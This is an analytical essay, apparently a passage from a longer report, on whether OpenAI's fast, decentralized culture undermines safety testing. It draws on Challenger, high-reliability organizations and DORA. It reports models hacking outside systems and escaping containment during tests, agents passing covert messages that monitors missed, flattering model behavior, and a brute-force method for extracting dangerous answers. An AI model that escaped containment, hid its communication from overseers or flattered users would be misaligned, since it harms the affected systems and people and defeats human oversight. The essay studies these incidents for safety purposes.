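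The three wrote in their letter that until that week staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This carries weight because the three had just lost their jobs. It is also consistent with the e-mails from the two employees whose warnings went unheeded, because a company can let people speak freely and still not act on what they say. If the three are right about the fear, OpenAI risks losing the part of its warning system that worked in May and June, when people noticed the problem.

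Bot Mutiny reported that David Robinson, who resigned at about the same time, also cited the Hugging Face breach when he criticized learning by trial and error. TechCrunch did not link his departure to the firings.

Other staff asked for a slower pace without leaving. According to the fired researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. That would be about one in eight of the roughly 3,000 employees French-Owen counted in mid-2025, and a smaller share if the company has kept growing. It's still a large number of people to sign such a petition at a company preparing to sell shares.

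By late November some employees had gone further. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources at or close to the two companies. They described internal models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff had found hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

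Two dozen sources is a lot for one article, but they are spread across two companies, and "many employees" could mean a few dozen or several hundred. Alarmed people are also more likely than others to talk to a reporter. But these sources had seen the unreleased models, and hardly any of their doubters have.

OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Six days later Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they proposed shared safety standards and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. They also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". The limits they proposed were for future systems, while OpenAI's worried employees were talking about the models it already had.

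Staff at the two companies were also debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only, which would slow releases a great deal. Keeping a model internal does not make it safe, as Anthropic told Mills, though it might look like caution from outside. The model chiefly responsible for the July incident was one that OpenAI had kept internal.

Keeping a model internal also reduces what outsiders are entitled to know. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most powerful models, but The Next Web pointed out that the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market. OpenAI's own monitoring rules, however, cover training and tests with tools for any model as capable as Sol, whether or not the company plans to sell it.

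## Does this way of working make careful safety testing harder?

OpenAI's leaders can hold back a model when they see a good reason to, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra. The case against the company's working habits is that they make it less likely that anyone finds such a reason, or passes it on in time. Critics tend to make only part of this case at once. In full, it rests on four claims:

1. OpenAI sets launch dates before anyone knows the test results.
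2. Work that starts without a plan reaches safety staff late.
3. When ownership is spread out, nobody has to act on a tester's doubt.
4. Constant operational load makes staff dismiss weak warnings.

Each could be true without the others. Many companies have fixed dates and overwork, but unplanned projects and scattered responsibility are more specific to OpenAI.

### Dates set before the results are in

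GPT-4o's test week in May 2024 fits this claim closely, since OpenAI invited staff to the launch party before testing began. When the launch date is fixed, any delay in training leaves less time for testing, because testers need the finished model. If a team plans to finish training four weeks before a launch and finishes three weeks late, the testers lose three-quarters of their time even though nobody decided to cut it.

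But the GPT-4o launch, the best example of a harmful deadline, is a poor example of bottom-up work, because OpenAI's leaders chose the date, reportedly to get ahead of Google's conference. A company that planned more centrally, with a detailed yearly roadmap, would have more dates like it, and its sales staff and customers would have made plans around them. The Codex team avoids planning six to twelve months ahead, so it has fewer promised dates to meet.

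The GPT-6.1 Astra case goes against the claim that this way of working makes careful safety testing harder. OpenAI gave up the planned October release because of the test results. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had also grown more persistent, a strength that the company had to weigh against the model's unauthorized behavior. Customers pay for persistence, so giving up the release also meant giving up a better product.

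The best reply to the critics is therefore that a bad test result can overturn a planned launch date, but this works only if the result arrives before the launch. GPT-6.1 Astra scored poorly on alignment tests that OpenAI already had. A short testing period does the most harm with faults that nobody has a test for yet, because the company may launch before it finds them.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the cancellation but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. His objection also applies to launch dates, because the people at OpenAI who can move a launch also chose its date and answer to investors if they miss it.

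### When safety staff hear about a project

The Atlantic reported that some employees in safety roles did not realize ChatGPT had launched. If that is right, the launch supports the second claim. Codex, which had several early prototypes according to Gizmodo, shows how this could happen. A safety reviewer who wanted to comment early would have had to find each prototype, and most of that effort would have been wasted because most prototypes are abandoned.

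Reviewers who arrive late can do less. Early on, a reviewer can still argue about the design, for instance whether an agent needs internet access at all. Once a team has spent seven weeks of nights and weekends on a product, the reviewer can mostly approve it or be the person delaying it.

The sycophancy update of April 2025 does not support the claim. It was one of a regular series of updates, and it went through the review steps OpenAI then had. Experienced testers used the model before release, but they had no test for sycophancy. A prototype can begin unnoticed, but it is hard to believe that anyone at OpenAI could train the frontier model underneath it without the safety staff having a chance to hear of it, because the chief scientist and the chief research officer ration the processors.

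OpenAI's defenders can also point out that its central review binds autonomous teams, because the rules depend on what a model can do, whoever built it. In August 2026, OpenAI required its strictest security for any work involving Astra or its specialized cyber models, and for all other work related to hacking. Teams that hadn't moved to the new systems had to wait. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, said the requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see," according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A team with a dangerous model therefore loses much of its independence while a team redesigning a menu keeps all of it, which seems a sensible way to run both kinds of work in one company. Parts of the review also now have to satisfy California and European law, as OpenAI explained in May 2026, which should make it harder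 for a favored team to get an exemption.

Central rules go out of date, though. eWeek reported that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack on their own. The rules also depend on someone recognizing that a piece of work is risky. For instance, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not cover the tests that went wrong in July 2026.

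A second reply is that safety researchers have the same freedom as everyone else to start looking into something that worries them without a place on a roadmap. In *Hello World*, the post that introduced its alignment research blog, OpenAI described safety research as "the shared work of many teams" and promised to publish early sketches and notes that would otherwise have stayed inside the company. This partly answers French-Owen's complaint about unpublished work.

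A researcher at OpenAI can invent a new safety test without permission but can't require anyone to pass it, as the sycophancy update showed. OpenAI already had researchers studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but it began to bring such work into its launch process only after withdrawing the update.

### Who has to act on a doubt?

OpenAI gives each project one owner, the directly responsible individual (DRI), so ownership of products is more concentrated than critics tend to assume. But no one is clearly responsible for investigating doubts about a product. The DRI answers for the launch and the tester for the tests, so a vague concern that no test covers is investigated only if someone cares enough to pursue it.

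The May 2026 warning supports the claim. OpenAI admitted that the importance of what an internal team had seen was "not apparent to the leaders" who handled the security incident in July. Those leaders had the authority to decide and went ahead without the team's information.

The sycophancy update supports it less well than it first appears to, because the doubt did reach the people deciding, and they overruled it. Interconnects, a newsletter about how companies build AI models, is sympathetic to the decision-makers. It roughly estimates that a release like this one has to satisfy hundreds of signals. Odd behavior is also common in new models, and testers often can't work out what is wrong, or whether they are imagining it. A manager who delayed every launch that felt slightly off to someone would launch very little. A faulty model and a harmless but unfamiliar one can feel the same to a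 tester.

GPT-6.1 Astra is again the counterexample. NPR attributed its delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's own researchers, and the head of safety publicly defended the decision. Unlike the people who disliked the April 2025 update, these researchers could point to poor test scores.

Research on dangerous work outside AI suggests what is missing. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what they called high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous operations with very few accidents. Examples include aircraft carriers, air traffic control centers and nuclear power plants. They found that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck has the authority and the duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without first asking a superior. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later identified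 habits that such organizations share, including paying close attention to small failures and letting the person who knows most make the decision, whatever their rank.

OpenAI already does part of what Weick and Sutcliffe would recommend, because its DRI is often a junior person who is close to the problem. But the DRI's expertise is in what the team is building, and the job mainly gives them the power to keep the work going, whereas even the most junior people on an aircraft carrier can stop operations.

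OpenAI's new rules on who may stop a research run, and its 30-minute limit on severe alerts, move it toward the carrier model. The nearest equivalent for product launches is its promise, made after the sycophancy update, that a tester's impression can block a release, though a manager still has to agree.

The research on high-reliability organizations is also an imperfect guide. Its founders chose organizations with good records, so we can't easily tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Aircraft carrier crews also launch and land the same aircraft thousands of times and know what a bad landing looks like, while OpenAI's testers face a new model every month or two and may not recognize the danger when they see it.

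### Weak warnings

On 27 June 2026, on-call staff dismissed a weak warning and let a test continue, which supports the fourth claim at least in part. It isn't clear that workload was the reason, since OpenAI has not said how many alerts they were handling or how long they had been working.

The alarm of 19 July points the other way. Staff connected it to the Hugging Face break-in by the next day, though they worked at the same company in the same summer and were presumably no better rested. The warning was much stronger by then, and that probably mattered more than the workload.

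People can dismiss weak warnings even when they aren't tired, as the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets had failed. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights. Each time, the shuttle came back safely, and engineers studied the damage and judged it an acceptable risk. Vaughan found that managers had followed the safety rules, while the amount of damage they considered normal grew one flight at a time. She called this the normalization of deviance.

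The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued that the cold forecast for the morning could stop the seals from working. NASA managers challenged their data, and Thiokol's managers then overruled them. The engineers had a strong feeling and a few suggestive measurements, but they were expected to make a solid quantitative case. OpenAI's testers were in a similar position with the flattering version of GPT-4o, though the immediate stakes were much lower.

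OpenAI's staff also had good reason to see strange behavior as normal. OpenAI pointed out that AI systems have cheated for at least a decade, mostly through simple shortcuts such as finding the answers on a public website. An engineer who has seen many models cheat harmlessly will naturally assume that the next one is harmless too. But the June alert came only about a month after the first known sighting of the agents' message system, whereas NASA saw damaged seals for years. The on-call staff may simply not have understood what they were seeing.

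Vaughan's case is a problem for critics of bottom-up work as well as for OpenAI. NASA had detailed plans, formal reviews at several levels and extensive paperwork, and people in the shuttle program still convinced themselves to launch. More planning alone would not have protected OpenAI from the same kind of mistake.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend treating an accident as the end of a chain of causes, as investigators in other dangerous industries do. One aviation method sorts these causes into four levels: the unsafe act itself, the conditions that made it likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the wider organization. The decision of 27 June has a plausible entry at every level:

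- The on-call staff let the test run.
- They were responding to an alert about a test that had not yet visibly broken anything.
- OpenAI's rules about who should stop a run were unclear enough that it later rewrote them.
- Executives had told two worried employees, months before, that tests had to move quickly.

Rested staff might well have made the same decision with the other three in place. Ezell and colleagues also note that aviation and healthcare keep formal records of near misses as well as accidents. The May sighting was a near miss, and if it had been routinely recorded, the people who handled the July outage could have found the record.

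The best reply to the fourth claim is that OpenAI now has automated monitors, which don't get tired, and stricter rules about severe alerts. These should help a great deal if the alerts are accurate often enough for people to keep taking them seriously.

### Are fast software teams less stable?

The largest surveys of software teams suggest that speed and care often don't compete, though most of the argument is based on the assumption that they do. DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research program at Google Cloud, has studied this for more than a decade. It measures speed by how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly the team recovers from a failed release. It measures instability by the share of releases that need an urgent fix and the share that are unplanned repairs.

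DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) drew on nearly 5,000 survey responses and sorted teams into seven groups. Two of them, each with 20% of the sample, were both faster and more stable than average, and DORA concluded that the trade-off between speed and stability is a "myth". Another 17% had stable systems but wasted effort on inefficient processes and reported high burnout, so adding procedures has drawbacks too.

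Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, explained in *DORA's software delivery performance metrics* that small changes are easier to understand and recover from. This is the reasoning behind OpenAI's incremental releases, and good evidence that its engineers are right to work this way on ordinary software.

It is less clear whether OpenAI is one of the fast and stable teams. The foreword to DORA's survey credits their success to automated tests, close monitoring and systems that let each team work independently. French-Owen found unreliable tests and a shared codebase in which teams got in each other's way. Few companies use AI to write code as heavily as OpenAI does, and DORA found that using more AI now speeds up software delivery, after appearing to slow it down the year before, but still makes it less stable. Harvey told TechTarget that he was not surprised, since "there's always pressure to move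 faster" and stability tends to come second.

The surveys are also weaker evidence than the word "myth" suggests. The teams rate themselves, and skilled engineers could make a team both fast and stable. The researchers use a group that makes up 7% of the sample as their example of speed without stability, but elsewhere they describe the same group as slow.

The bigger limitation is that DORA would count a crash the same as a chatbot that encourages a vulnerable person's delusions. By its definitions, the sycophancy update was one failed release that took a few days to recover from, which is a tolerable result for a large service.

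### A fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations

Simple arithmetic is enough to work out which faults OpenAI can safely find by releasing a model. Suppose a fault appears at random in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test conversations is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Test conversations | Chance of seeing the fault at least once |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10% |
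| 3,000 | about 26% |
| 10,000 | about 63% |
| 30,000 | about 95% |

If a fault appears in about one in 10,000 conversations, testers need to run about 30,000 conversations to be fairly sure of seeing it once. If OpenAI then releases the model to 500 million users and each has one conversation, about 50,000 of them will encounter the fault.

A short schedule doesn't rule out generating 30,000 test conversations, because a computer can do it very quickly. Reading them is harder. At one minute each, a person would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. OpenAI would have to use an automated grader, which has to be built to detect the right problems. If that grader wrongly flags just 1% of good conversations, it will produce about 300 false alarms along with the three real cases. With 100 harmless conversations for each faulty one, even a reviewer who wasn't overworked might reasonably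 start to skim and miss a real case.

Gradual release can do some of this job better. If OpenAI gives the model to 30,000 users first, there is the same 95% chance that somebody meets the fault, but on average only three people do. Those users also ask things that no tester would think of. If the company can then restore the old version in a day, it spares almost all of the 50,000. For a fault such as a rude answer or a broken feature, this works very well, and more weeks of testing would probably be a waste.

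Catching a fault after release depends on someone reporting it. If a fault affects one in 10,000 users and only one in 20 of those affected complains, OpenAI needs about 600,000 users to have a 95% chance of at least one complaint, and by then about 60 people have met the fault. When the fault is flattery, feedback can even be positive, because some users like it. In April 2025 the trial users liked it, and OpenAI then released the update quickly, giving up most of the protection that a gradual release offers.

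Restoring the old version can't take back private data that an agent has leaked, or bring back someone who killed themselves after a conversation. For harms like these, even three cases during a gradual release are too many, so testing has to come before release. Deliberate misuse is worse still, because an attacker can keep trying until they trigger a fault that an ordinary user would rarely see. Someone who wants a dangerous answer can have a program ask for it 10,000 times in slightly different ways. If each attempt has a one-in-10,000 chance of working, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting the answer at least once, and more attempts can make success nearly certain.

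This is also the main limit on iterative deployment. OpenAI thinks it is safer that AI models have become more useful steadily, over years. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz called the document that set out this doctrine mostly very good, but objected that a company that waits to see harm before it responds may respond too late. A commenter on the copy posted to the forum LessWrong compared AI companies' safety frameworks to stopping just short of a cliff edge, and "not a second earlier". That can work only if the company knows exactly where the edge is. In its own framework, OpenAI accepts much of this criticism for the most severe harms.

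Staged launches and rollbacks did not apply to the July break-in. The models did the damage during a test, so OpenAI had no launch to stage and no old version to restore. A rollback also can't undo access to another company's servers.

### Competition, money and growth

OpenAI might test in a hurry for reasons that have little to do with how its teams work, and competition is the most likely one. The testers who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025 blamed competition for their short schedules, and OpenAI seems to have chosen GPT-4o's launch date because of Google's conference. OpenAI's safety rules also allow for competition, in the clause about less careful rivals that Fortune (2025) reported.

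Commercial pressure is hard to separate from competition. In its 2024 report on departing safety staff, Fortune pointed to OpenAI's turn toward products and noted that it had recently hired a chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and a chief product officer, Kevin Weil. A company with a strict roadmap would have made the same hires if it were making the same turn toward products, and it might have rushed them out more efficiently.

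Growth could explain the lost warnings. After the rapid hiring that Entrepreneur described, most people were new, and a new employee who sees something odd may not know whom to tell. The carrier studies complicate this explanation, because a carrier's crew also turns over constantly and the ship stays safe. The Berkeley researchers attributed much of that safety to endless training and well-understood procedures. A company that relies on colleagues noticing one another's Slack messages has less protection when most of those colleagues are strangers. OpenAI's way of working therefore probably makes rapid growth more dangerous, so growth and culture are not really separate explanations.

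Companies that run themselves differently from OpenAI had similar trouble, which is rough evidence that OpenAI's culture was not the main cause of its trouble in July. Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Anthropic blamed part of its trouble on a misconfiguration that had connected its tests to the internet while the models were told that they were in a simulation. That is an ordinary setup mistake that could happen at a company with any style of management.

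This makes it likely that the break-ins were mainly caused by conditions the companies share. Models' hacking skills had improved faster than the systems meant to contain them, and all four companies were under pressure to keep up with one another. The comparison is crude, though, because no company at the frontier works slowly enough to serve as a control. None of the four has said how many tests it ran, so nobody can work out whose models escaped most often. A company that searches its records carefully will also find more incidents than one that doesn't.

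The comparison is also more useful for explaining why the models escaped than why OpenAI took so long to notice. Staff saw the warning signs in May and again in June, and OpenAI concluded that weaknesses in how it escalated them contributed to the incident. Competition can explain why OpenAI was running so many tests so quickly, but not why the people in charge still hadn't heard by July what one team saw in May. Scattered responsibility explains that delay better than any of the three rival causes.
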